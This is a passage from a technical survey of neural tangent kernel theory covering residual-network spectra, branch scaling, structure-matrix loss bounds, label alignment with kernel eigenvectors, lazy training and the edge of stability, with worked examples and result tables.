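When inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, the NTK's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, each with a frequency k that measures how rapidly it varies over the sphere. Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* that the eigenvalues of a fully connected residual network fall like k^(−d), as they do in a plain ReLU network. Barzilai and colleagues obtained the same bounds, up to constants, for convolutional networks with and without skip connections. So at a fixed depth, skip connections do not change the power law that sets how much longer fine detail takes to learn than coarse patterns.

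Skip connections do change the constants. In a convolutional network, expanding the residual recursion gives a weighted sum over networks of different depths. The shallower networks in this sum have small receptive fields, so functions that depend on a few neighbouring pixels have larger eigenvalues than they would without skip connections, and gradient descent learns them sooner.

In a fully connected network without biases, a small branch scale can also slow learning at half of the frequencies. Belfer and colleagues extended the result that the kernel converges to a two-layer kernel, so that it covers every γ above 0.5 and at most 1. Like Huang and colleagues, they freeze the first and last layers. The two-layer kernel's power series has no odd powers above the first, so its eigenvalues are zero for odd frequencies from 3 upwards. In a very deep network of this kind, gradient descent would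 hardly correct errors that change sign between x and −x, except linear ones. Adding biases or using α = 1/√L avoids the problem.

They also measured how steeply the kernel falls as two inputs move apart. For a small angle θ, the normalised residual kernel falls from 1 by about

(θ/2π) · (1 + α²L)/(1 + α²).

For two examples, this drop equals λmin. With α = 1, it grows in proportion to depth, at half the rate of a plain network. It tends to θ/π with α = 1/√L and to θ/2π with α = 1/L. A steep kernel keeps close pairs well conditioned, but it also limits how much the network learns about an input from its neighbours.

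In their experiments, the steep kernels lost accuracy as depth increased. These are test accuracies for kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Layers | Plain | Residual, α = 1/L | Residual, α = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 58.3% | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 48.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| SVHN | 5 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| SVHN | 100 | 21.1% | 74.9% | 78.1% |

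On smaller datasets from the UCI collection, α = 1 did no better than the plain kernel at 100 layers. Both scored near 80%, while the two decaying scales scored about 85%. The comparison is uneven because Belfer and colleagues could report α = 1 for only 63 of the 90 datasets. They attribute the missing results to condition number problems, which are unexpected given the moderate limit of (N + 3)/3.

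Belfer and colleagues conclude that plain and residual kernels perform about equally well when each is used at its best depth. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion, but on SVHN the residual kernel with α = 1/√L scored four points higher than the plain one even at five layers.

### Less dependence on the initial weights

Skip connections have a clearer advantage when the weight variance is not at its critical value. During backpropagation, a plain ReLU layer multiplies the expected squared gradient by half the weight variance. A residual layer multiplies it by 1 plus α² times half the weight variance, which is never below 1, so the gradient cannot vanish. Hayou and colleagues proved that the expected squared gradient also stays bounded at any depth if the sum of α² over the layers stays bounded. They call such a network a Stable ResNet. With a constant α, the gradient grows exponentially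 with depth.

Over 100 layers, these factors multiply to:

| Weight variance | Plain | Residual, α = 1 | Residual, α = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 10³⁰ | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 7.2 |

In a plain ReLU network without biases, this factor rescales the whole kernel and leaves κ unchanged, so in principle a different step size could cancel it. With tanh, κ also changes, and grows exponentially with depth if the variance is too small. A branch scale of 1/√L should also prevent this, because each layer then changes the kernel by only about 1/L of its size.

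The table also shows that adding an identity path without scaling the branch makes exploding gradients worse. At the critical variance of 2, the plain network needs no correction, but the unscaled residual network's kernel roughly doubles at every layer. The largest stable step size therefore roughly halves with each layer, unless something such as batch normalisation controls the scale.

Hayou and colleagues studied two stable branch scales, α = 1/√L for every layer and 1/(√l log(l + 1)) for layer l. The second makes later layers contribute less. For both, they proved that the NTK at infinite depth can still approximate any continuous function, provided the network has biases or the inputs lie on a sphere. So λmin is positive for any finite set of distinct inputs, but the theorem does not give its size.

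They also computed the spectrum for 1,000 random points on a circle, scaling the largest eigenvalue to 1. With either stable choice, the next-largest eigenvalues of the NTK levelled off as depth increased, while in the unscaled network they decayed towards zero. The unscaled kernel still does not become singular, because in its limit all the other eigenvalues equal 3/1,003 of the largest. The larger ones fall to this level and the smallest rise to it, so κ ends up moderate even though the kernel loses its information about the inputs.

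### A steadier kernel at finite width

Scaled branches also reduce the randomness of the kernel in a finite network. Littwin and Wolf (2020), in *Residual Tangent Kernels*, proved a counterpart to Hanin and Nica's result for plain networks. For a single input x, their ratio E[K(x, x)²]/E[K(x, x)]² behaves like

exp( (C/m) · Σ α²/(1 + α²) ),

where the sum runs over the residual blocks and C is a constant. (They write α for the square of the branch scale.) The sum equals sL, the effective depth from before, so the same number determines both how far the kernel moves with depth and how much it fluctuates.

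In a plain network with 100 layers of width 100, the corresponding exponential is e⁵, or 148. If C were also 5, the exponential for a residual network would be 12 with α = 1 and 1.05 with α = 1/√L. The fluctuations are still exponential in L/m when α is constant, but with α = 1/√L the diagonal entries converge to their limit even if depth and width go to infinity together. Littwin and Wolf found that the same convergence holds at any weight scale in DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

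The width bounds that Huang and colleagues report are also smaller for networks with skip connections. To bring a kernel entry within a relative error of about ε of its limit, a width of order L/ε⁴ is sufficient for α = 1/√L, and 1/ε⁴ for α = 1/L, up to logarithms. For plain networks, they quote a bound of L⁶/ε⁴ from Arora and colleagues. All three widths are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they do not prove that plain networks need to be wider.

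Littwin and Wolf's theorem covers only the kernel's diagonal entries, so it does not bound λmin or κ. A steady kernel is also not always an advantage. Littwin and Wolf suggest that deep residual networks may behave more like fixed kernels than plain networks do, but Hanin and Nica suspect that deep networks can adapt to the data because their kernels can change.

### Trained networks

Hayou and colleagues tested branch scaling in convolutional residual networks with batch normalisation, averaging three runs for each setting. These are their test accuracies:

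| Dataset | Layers | α = 1 | α = 1/√L | Decreasing with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 104 | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 74.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 104 | 75.1% | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 32 | 62.8% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 104 | 65.3% | 66.7% | 66.6% |

Scaling made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. On the two harder datasets it helped more in the deeper network, by up to 2.4 percentage points. The unscaled networks also improved with depth on all three datasets, so they do not show the collapse that the infinite-width theory predicts for α = 1. Batch normalisation, which the theory leaves out, may be one reason, and 104 layers may be too few for the collapse to appear.

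The feature kernels matched the predictions much more closely. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the unscaled fully connected residual kernel was the most accurate at 50 layers, at 50.1%, compared with 48.7% for the decreasing scale and 48.1% for 1/√L. At 1,000 layers its accuracy fell to 17.9%, while the scaled kernels stayed at 48.8% and 47.2% respectively. Hayou and colleagues normalised the unscaled kernel for this test, so numerical overflow does not explain the drop.

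Neither experiment measures λmin or the number of steps to a given training loss, and neither includes a plain network. They support scaling the branches of very deep residual networks, but they do not show that skip connections speed up training by improving κ.

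## Can one bound cover width, initialisation and skip connections together?

The theorems so far handle width, initialisation and skip connections separately, and most of them need wide layers or a nearly constant kernel. In *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality*, Qi (2026) tries to cover all three with one bound that holds at any width and at any point in training. Qi replaces the NTK matrix with a small matrix for each training example. The bound for the squared loss is correct, but the small matrices leave out how a step on one example affects the others, and this interaction is what makes training slow in most of the cases above.

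### One small matrix for each example

For a network with k outputs, such as ten for digit classification, let J be the Jacobian of the outputs at one input x, with one row per output and one column per parameter. The structure matrix A = JJᵀ is k × k, and its entry (i, j) is the inner product of the parameter gradients of outputs i and j.

Let g be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀg, so, as in the earlier dataset-level inequality, its squared length lies between λmin‖g‖² and λmax‖g‖². Here λmin and λmax belong to A, and the k outputs of one example replace the N examples. For the squared loss, g is the predictions minus the labels and the loss is ½‖g‖², so

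‖gradient‖²/(2λmax) ≤ loss ≤ ‖gradient‖²/(2λmin).

The bound holds at any width as long as λmin is positive. Averaging it over the training set bounds the training loss in terms of the gradient energy, which for the squared loss is the average squared length of the per-example gradients.

### Other losses

The same argument works for any loss whose shape, as a function of the outputs, we can bound. Suppose that moving the outputs by u always raises the loss above its tangent plane by at least φ(u), where φ depends only on the length of u and increases with it. The lowest possible loss is then at least

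loss + min over u of (g·u + φ(u)) = loss − φ*(g),

where φ*(g), the convex conjugate of φ, is the largest value of g·u − φ(u). So the loss exceeds its minimum by at most φ*(g). If φ(u) is ½‖u‖², then φ*(g) is ½‖g‖², as for the squared loss. A second function Φ, which bounds the rise from above, gives a lower bound in the same way. Replacing ‖g‖ by ‖gradient‖/√λmin in the upper bound and by ‖gradient‖/√λmax in the lower one brings in the structure matrix.

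Qi allows φ(0) to be negative so that the loss can be non-convex. A zero gradient then guarantees only that the loss is within −φ(0) of its minimum. Most standard losses are convex in the outputs, so φ(0) can be zero for them. A deep network's loss as a function of its parameters would need a φ(0) far below zero, so Qi treats the loss and the network separately.

For cross-entropy, g is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the correct class has probability o, the loss −log o is at most (1 − o)/o, and this is at most ‖g‖² divided by the smallest predicted probability, o_min. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, an earlier paper, therefore gives

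‖gradient‖²/(2 ln 2 · λmax) ≤ loss ≤ ‖gradient‖²/(o_min · λmin).

The later paper divides the upper bound by four, which makes it false. With two classes and a structure matrix equal to the identity, the values are:

| Probability of the correct class | Lower bound, earlier paper | Loss | Upper bound, earlier paper | Upper bound, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
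| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.00014 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

The lower bound falls much faster than the loss, even though A is perfectly conditioned, because of the same slowdown that makes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality fail under cross-entropy.

### What the structure matrix leaves out

For a network with one output, A is a single number, so its eigenvalue ratio is always one. Under the squared loss, both bounds then equal the loss, so the inequality cannot distinguish networks that train quickly from those that don't.

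In the earlier two-example ReLU network, with inputs 10 degrees apart and only the first layer trained, both structure matrices equal ½, while the NTK matrix has a condition number of 28. The gradient energy is ½ whether the two errors are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1. But gradient descent follows the sum of the two gradients, whose squared length is 1.93 in the first case and only 0.07 in the second, because there the gradients nearly cancel.

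With k outputs, the full NTK matrix has Nk rows, and the structure matrices are the k by k blocks on its diagonal. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the eigenvalues of each block lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full matrix. So if any structure matrix is badly conditioned, the full NTK matrix is too, but the converse need not hold.

If the two inputs are identical and have the labels 1 and −1, gradient descent settles at an output of zero. The total gradient is zero there, although each example still has a loss of ½ and a structure matrix of ½. The bound holds because the separate gradients are not zero. So a positive λmin ensures that the examples' gradients cannot all vanish while some example still has an error, but the training loss can still have bad stationary points where those gradients cancel.

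The bound is therefore informative about training only if training reduces the gradient energy. Qi proves a theorem about this for a generalised form of stochastic gradient descent. In the ordinary case with one example per batch, the gradient energy falls to about 2σ², where σ² is an assumed upper limit on the variance of the single-example gradients. The gradient energy is the squared length of the average gradient plus this variance. The theorem controls the first term but only assumes a limit on the second, which stays large when examples conflict. Qi accepts that the gradient energy need not converge to zero.

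The earlier paper restores the interaction between examples through a number M, the largest change that any step causes in the average loss on examples outside the batch. With one example per batch and a step size of 1/(2B), where B bounds the curvature, the gradient energy is guaranteed to approach at most 4B(N − 1)M. M is zero if the examples share no parameters, but it counts decreases in loss as well as increases. In the two-example network with a fixed kernel and both errors equal to 1, the first step lowers the other example's loss by 0.36, so the guaranteed level is at least 0.71. This is above the starting gradient energy of 0.5, even though gradient descent can fit both examples exactly.

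A gradient can also vanish because the structure matrix is zero, as it is at a = b = 0 in the two-parameter network f(x) = abx. Qi conjectures that general non-convex problems are hard partly because lowering the gradient energy can also lower the structure matrix's eigenvalues.

### More parameters, or more width?

Qi's first proposition about architecture concerns the number of parameters, p. It assumes that the k outputs' gradient vectors are independent and uniformly distributed in a p-dimensional ball. When p is large, nearly all of the ball's volume is near its surface, so the vectors have nearly equal lengths. They are also nearly perpendicular, so A is close to a multiple of the identity.

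Qi, Gong and Li (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Optimization Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, set out the two tools needed to make this precise. One is a lemma that bounds the lengths and inner products of random points in a ball, and the other is the Gershgorin circle theorem. Together they give, with probability at least 1 − O(1/k),

λmax/λmin ≤ (ζ² + kη)/(ζ² − kη),

where η = √(6 log k/(p − 1)) and ζ = 1 − 2 log k/p. For ten outputs, the bound is 2.2 with 10,000 parameters and 1.08 with a million. It gives no information below about 1,400 parameters, or below about 41 million if there are 1,000 outputs.

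Real gradients are not independent in this way. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient of every output with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights is a multiple of the same vector, the input x. A 784-pixel input gives each neuron 784 weights, but their gradients contribute only one random number per output to the structure matrix. Increasing the input dimension therefore adds parameters without improving the ratio.

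We can check this with random-matrix theory. Suppose we train both layers of a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, ten outputs and Gaussian weights in the NTK scaling. The ratio is then about 1.3, whatever the input dimension. With 784 inputs the network has 794,000 parameters, and the proposition would put the ratio below 1.09. The independence assumption therefore gives a wrong answer here. Qi calls it an idealised simplification, because shared parameters correlate the gradients.

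The ratio approaches one as the width grows, because the structure matrix tends to a multiple of the identity. The output layer helps because the gradients of different outputs with respect to their own output weights are exactly perpendicular. In the standard parameterisation, the output layer's contribution also grows with width, so it can bring the ratio close to one without any independence in the earlier layers.

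The effect of depth is harder to explain with a theory based on parameter counts. In the critical networks that Combette and colleagues studied, the spread of these eigenvalues grows with depth under Gaussian weights and shrinks under orthogonal ones, although the number of parameters is the same at any given depth. The proposition predicts a smaller ratio in both cases, because extra layers add parameters.

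### The skip-connection proposition

The second proposition compares L blocks with and without skip connections. Let δ < 1 be the most that any block's Jacobian stretches a vector, and let ν bound the derivative of a block's output with respect to its own parameters. A gradient that passes back through j plain blocks has a size of at most νδʲ. With skip connections, the limit is ν(1 + δ)ʲ. Squaring these limits and adding them over the blocks gives

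- plain network: λmax ≤ ν²/(1 − δ²)
- residual network: λmax ≤ ν²(1 + δ)^(2L)/((1 + δ)² − 1).

The upper bound on log λmax thus grows linearly with depth in the residual network and stays constant in the plain one.

Both results are upper bounds, so they do not show that λmax grows in the residual network or shrinks in the plain one. For example, if each block's Jacobian is −½ times the identity, adding the skip path makes it +½ times the identity, so the gradient halves in size at every block with or without the skip connection. Neither result covers λmin, for which Qi relies on measurement.

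Larger eigenvalues are not an advantage in themselves either. Qi argues that they tighten the bounds on the loss, but the upper bound is always λmax/λmin times the lower one, whatever the size of the eigenvalues. If every entry of J grows tenfold, the eigenvalues and the squared gradient both grow a hundredfold, and under the squared loss neither bound changes.

The assumption δ < 1 is also less standard than it looks. The earlier paper argues that blocks shrink gradients because, under initialisations such as He's, which sets the weight variance to 2/m, the entries of their Jacobians are much smaller than 1. In a layer of width 1,000, a typical weight is indeed about 0.045. But each neuron has 1,000 of them, and together they form a vector of length 1.4. For a wide, fully connected ReLU layer with as many inputs as outputs, random-matrix theory gives:

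| Initialisation | Weight variance | Largest singular value of the Jacobian | Average factor on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 2/m | 2.41 | 1 |
| Xavier | 1/m | 1.71 | 1/2 |
| PyTorch default | 1/(3m) | 0.99 | 1/6 |

Under He initialisation, which is critical for ReLU, some directions grow by a factor of 2.4 and the average squared gradient does not shrink. Only the PyTorch default satisfies the assumption, and it barely does so, whereas δ is far below 1 in Qi's discussion.

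### Eigenvalues at initialisation

Qi measured the eigenvalues of A in two small custom networks, each with and without skip connections, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In separate sweeps, Qi raised a width setting from 16 to 1,600 with a single block, and the number of blocks from 1 to 100 at a width setting of 64.

As the width grew, both extreme eigenvalues rose unevenly, levelled off and moved closer together. With depth, they fell rapidly in the plain networks but grew roughly exponentially in the residual ones. The ratio of λmax to λmin fell with both width and depth. This agrees with the parameter-count prediction but differs from what Combette and colleagues found for Gaussian weights, though they used different networks and initialisations.

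The initialisation probably accounts for much of the contrast between plain and residual networks. The earlier paper reports the same pattern in two such networks and states that all its models use the PyTorch default. For fully connected ReLU layers, that default multiplies the average squared gradient by 1/6 per layer, or by about 10⁻⁷⁸ over 100 layers. If each residual block is one such layer, the factor is 1 + 1/6 per block, or about five million over 100 blocks. Neither paper reports comparing initialisations across depths. The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion from kernel theory that skip connections protect gradients when the weight variance is too small.

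Training a bias for each output in the last layer also limits the decay in a plain network. In PyTorch's parameterisation, these biases add the identity matrix to A, so no eigenvalue of A can fall below 1 at any depth.

### Do the bounds track the loss?

Qi compared the logarithm of the loss during training with the logarithms of ‖gradient‖²/λmin and ‖gradient‖²/λmax. The later paper covers image and text classification with convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, and includes several losses besides cross-entropy. In the main image experiments, the correlation between the loss and its bounds, computed over a sliding window of 50 recorded points, approached 1 as training continued.

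For the squared loss, a high correlation follows mostly from the algebra. The loss lies between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of λmax/λmin, so if this ratio changes little while the loss falls a lot, all three must fall together. With one output, the correlation would be exactly 1 even if training were extremely slow.

The earlier experiments are a little more informative because they also tracked the gradient energy without dividing by the eigenvalues. On two sets of only 16 images each, drawn from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient energy followed the prediction error closely once the eigenvalues had settled. Its correlation with the error was generally lower than that of the full bounds, which shows that the eigenvalues changed enough during training to matter. However, the correlations used a sliding window of only four points, and even unrelated curves often correlate strongly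 over so short a stretch.

After training custom networks on the true MNIST labels, Qi also recomputed the loss and its bounds with randomly chosen wrong labels. The parameters and the structure matrices stayed the same, but the gradients became very large and the bounds no longer followed the loss. Qi concludes that the bounds are informative only once training has made the gradient energy small.

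The shape of the cross-entropy loss offers a simpler explanation, if the check used that loss. When a two-class network gives the wrong label a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that label is 6.9 and ‖g‖² is about 2. At one in a million, the loss doubles to 13.8, but the gradient barely changes, with ‖g‖² still about 2. Under the squared loss, changing the labels could not widen the relative gap between the bounds, because that gap depends only on A.

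Qi describes the evidence as correlational because the functions φ and Φ are intractable for these networks and the experiments compare the shapes of curves rather than the exact values of the bounds. Qi also notes that the bounds are uninformative when A is singular and concern optimisation, not generalisation. Neither paper tests whether networks with a smaller eigenvalue ratio need fewer steps to reach a given training loss.

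## Does the smallest eigenvalue predict how fast real networks train?

On real data, networks usually train much faster than λmin predicts. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 steps. The loss fell quickly, while the worst-case guarantee computed from λmin at initialisation stayed almost flat because λmin was so small.

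The guarantee is still correct, but it has to cover the worst possible labels, and real labels are far from that case.

### How labels divide among the eigenvectors

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors reported that large networks can fit random labels perfectly, but more slowly than true ones. Neither λmin nor κ can explain the difference, because K at initialisation depends only on the inputs and the network, and shuffling the labels does not change it.

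Arora and colleagues explained the difference in their 2019 paper on two-layer networks, using the labels' components along the eigenvectors vᵢ of the limiting NTK matrix. If the outputs start near zero, the training error vector starts near the label vector y, and

‖e(t)‖ ≈ √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ·y)² ).

They proved this, to within an error ε, for the two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained. The initial weights have to be small to keep the initial outputs near zero, and this raises the required width to order N⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁶ε⁴), where δ is the allowed failure probability.

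They then tested the formula on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. In a third test, they used the eigenvector of λmin as the labels, and training was extremely slow, as the worst-case bound predicts.

Marreddy and Liu measured how the components depend on the eigenvalue. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, they found roughly

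(vᵢ·y)² ∝ λᵢ² for the labels, and (vᵢ·e)² ∝ λᵢ for the training error vector.

Both relations appeared in a fully connected network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet-10. The experiments used batches of 100 images to avoid numerical problems with tiny eigenvalues, and the results were averaged over all batches. The relations also persisted during training. For the smallest eigenvalues, a fixed kernel would give the same result, because the corresponding components of the error have hardly begun to shrink.

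The exponent is 2 because similar inputs tend to have similar labels. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, the slow eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2 and its eigenvalue is proportional to θ. The squared projection of the labels onto it is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If the labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, the squared projection is at most of order θ², and therefore λmin². In the two-layer ReLU example, moving the inputs from 10 degrees apart to 1 degree lowers λmin about twelvefold and this bound a hundredfold.

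This argument gives only an upper bound on the projection, and for larger datasets Marreddy and Liu prove this bound for just one eigenvector, the one associated with a close pair. The exponent of 1 is so far only an empirical finding. They suggest that the network's initial outputs also vary smoothly with the input, but the same two-input calculation would then give an exponent of at least 2.

### Why alignment speeds up training

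Suppose that the squared components of the initial error are cλᵢ, for some constant c. With a fixed kernel the loss after t steps is

loss(t) = (c/2) Σᵢ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ = (c/2) tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗ K],

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Patterns with large eigenvalues start out large but shrink quickly. Patterns with small eigenvalues shrink slowly, but they contribute little to the loss in the first place.

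To see the size of the effect, take 1,000 eigenvalues that fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, down to one millionth. Then κ is a million. With η = 1, the number of steps needed to reduce the loss to 1% of its initial value depends almost entirely on where the errors lie:

| Squared error components | Steps |
|---|---|
| Proportional to λ² | 6 |
| Proportional to λ | 1,300 |
| All equal, as for random labels | 1.3 million |
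| All on the smallest eigenvalue | 2.3 million |

The first row applies when the labels follow the measured power law and the outputs start at zero. The second row applies when the training error vector follows its own measured law. With random labels, nearly all of the advantage disappears, and the worst-case estimate is too high by less than a factor of two.

Alignment postpones the effect of the small eigenvalues but does not remove it. In the second row, reducing the loss to 0.01% instead of 1% takes about 460,000 steps, because most of the remaining error lies along the slow eigenvectors. Marreddy and Liu prove that if the eigenvalues fall like i^(−q) with q > 1, reaching a loss of ε takes at most about ε^(−q/(q − 1)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the step size. For very small ε, the bound stops growing at about N^q, which is of order 1/λmin.

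Their main theorem bounds the loss above and below by nearly the same multiple of the trace formula, plus or minus a small error. Summing the alignment relation over all eigenvectors gives c = 2 · loss(0)/tr K, so the kernel and the initial loss determine the whole predicted curve. They compared this curve with full-batch training on 1,000 examples from each of the datasets above, with a step size of 0.01. In their plots, the prediction follows the measured loss far more closely than the λmin bound does, but they report no error figures.

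The theorem requires the proportionality to hold closely for every eigenvector. The measurements don't establish this, because they are averages over many batches and the largest eigenvalues deviate. The required width also still depends on λmin, growing as λmin^(−(6L + 4)), where L here counts the hidden layers. With five hidden layers, halving λmin multiplies the required width by about 17 billion.

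This may be pessimistic, because the weights also move less when the labels are aligned. Arora and colleagues showed that the weights move a total distance of about √(yᵀK⁻¹y), the square root of the sum of (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ. For a label vector of length one and the eigenvalues in the example, the distance is 1.2 if the squared components are proportional to λ², and 578 if they are all equal. A shorter distance limits how much the kernel can change.

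A physics application shows that a fit can succeed with only a small part of the spectrum. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) trained a network with 763 parameters to recover the distributions of quarks and gluons inside the proton. They used 2,968 synthetic data points with realistic noise, so they knew the correct answer. Each pattern's learning time depended on the NTK and on how sensitive the data were to that pattern, and these times spanned about 14 orders of magnitude. In 20,000 steps, the network had time to learn about 30 of the roughly 106 patterns that were numerically distinguishable from zero. Those 30 were enough to recover the true distributions within the estimated errors, and the slower patterns mostly added noise.

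### The same condition number, different training

All of this assumes that K stays fixed. That is nearly true in lazy training, where the parameters move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation. Making the network very wide is one way to produce lazy training, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the scale of the output determines whether training is lazy.

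Multiplying a network's output by s and dividing the loss by s² changes the Jacobian from J to sJ and the kernel from K to s²K. Every eigenvalue grows by the same factor, so the condition number κ does not change. Under gradient flow, the parameters move at the rate Jᵀe/s and the scaled output moves at the rate JJᵀe = Ke, where e is the training error vector for the scaled output. If the initial output is zero, the initial error is the same for every s, so training starts at the same speed, but the parameters have to move only about 1/s as far.

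For the two-parameter network f(x) = abx, the tangent kernel changes less during training when the output is multiplied by a larger factor s. Training starts at a = 1, b = 0 and fits s·f(x) to the label 1 at x = 1. The kernel of f at that point is K = a² + b², which begins at 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and ab = 1/s at the fit, so K ends at √(1 + 4/s²). This is 2.24 for s = 1, 1.02 for s = 10 and 1.0002 for s = 100.

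Width leads to lazy training through the same mechanism. In a two-layer network of width m, training becomes lazy as m grows if the output is scaled by the usual factor of 1/√m, but not if it is scaled by 1/m. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every initial weight also makes training lazier, provided the initial output stays small. This doubling multiplies the output by 2 for each layer and leaves κ unchanged.

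Chizat and colleagues proved that for every output scale s above a threshold, the error under the squared loss decays at least as fast as e^(−λmin t/4). The threshold grows like λmin^(−3/2), so a badly conditioned network needs a larger s for the guarantee to apply.

They also tested the idea on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, with CIFAR-10. They varied the output scale s from 1 to 10 million, kept the type of initialisation and the initial step size the same, and subtracted each network's initial output so that its output started at zero. If the kernel were fixed, all these networks would train at the same speed. Instead, accuracy dropped as s grew, and after 70 passes through the data the training loss was still far from zero for every s of 10 or more.

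Widening the networks did not close the gap:

| Network | Training accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 61.0% | 99.9% | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 55.0% | 99.4% | 56.7% | 91.0% |

Chizat and colleagues attribute the low training accuracy to poor conditioning. For 500 images and ten outputs, the kernel of VGG-11 has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell roughly as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. Karakida and colleagues' theory predicts one large eigenvalue per output. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the poor conditioning seems to come more from the network than from the data.

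These results support the eigenvalue theory for lazy networks, where small eigenvalues held training back even with real labels. But the initial κ doesn't fully predict how well a network trains, since at s = 1 the network starts with the same κ and trains much better. Changes in the kernel during training must account for most of that difference.

### How much the kernel changes in practice

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that a fixed kernel cannot represent feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representations to the task. In *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues measured the kernels of fully connected networks with three and four layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to find out when feature learning fades. They trained the networks with cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser, and averaged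 over 20 networks for each setting.

The trace of the kernel grew throughout training. After an initial phase, each tenfold reduction in the training loss increased the trace by about the same amount in networks of different widths. The effective rank, which estimates how many eigenvalues contribute substantially to the trace, fell during most of training. The spectrum therefore became more concentrated as the loss fell, so it is unlikely that the networks trained well because their conditioning improved. However, the trace and effective rank do not determine λmin or κ.

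Wider networks started with a larger trace, so the relative change was smaller. Beyond a certain width, the relative change fell roughly as m^(−0.8) with three layers and m^(−0.7) with four. Nikolaou and colleagues put this transition at a width of about 500 for the two MNIST datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They note that the feed-forward layers of large language models are over ten times wider, at 14,336 units in Mistral-7B, and suggest that such models may behave partly like fixed kernels.

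That extrapolation is doubtful because the width experiments used small training sets. In a separate experiment with small networks, the same study found that more data makes the trace grow faster relative to the fall in the loss. The transition may therefore occur at a much larger width for models trained on large datasets.

The kernel often changes mostly early in training. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues found in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) that the kernel evolves at first and then changes very little. Chiefa and colleagues saw the same pattern in their proton fits. They took the kernel from step 15,000, held it fixed and applied it to freshly initialised outputs. Its predictions mostly agreed with the trained networks, both early in training and at the end. A kernel taken after the early phase can therefore describe training well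 even when the initial one does not.

### The edge of stability

The kernel's largest eigenvalue, λmax, also changes during training. Under the squared loss, it is close to the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, when the errors are small. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness nearly always kept rising while it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. When it passed this stability limit, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as expected from theory.

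However, training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss rose on some steps but fell over long periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks, deep linear networks and a transformer.

Rising sharpness during training can greatly lower the stability limit on the step size η. For a VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, the sharpness was 6.3 at initialisation, giving a limit of 0.32. Under gradient flow, the sharpness rose to 2,227.6. To stay below the stability limit throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, gradient descent finished in 329 steps.

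The largest eigenvalue along the gradient-flow path is therefore a poor guide to the usable step size, because a larger step prevents the network from reaching such sharp regions. The initial value was a better guide here, but it is not a strict limit. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Lewkowycz and co-authors in which networks whose initial sharpness was above 2/η sometimes jumped to a flatter region and then trained normally. Cohen and colleagues also found that fixing the step size at the inverse of the initial sharpness worked better than resetting it to the inverse of the current sharpness during training.

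The two-parameter network shows how oscillation can lower the curvature. One gradient step on f(x) = abx, with training error e at x = 1, changes a² − b² to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²e²).

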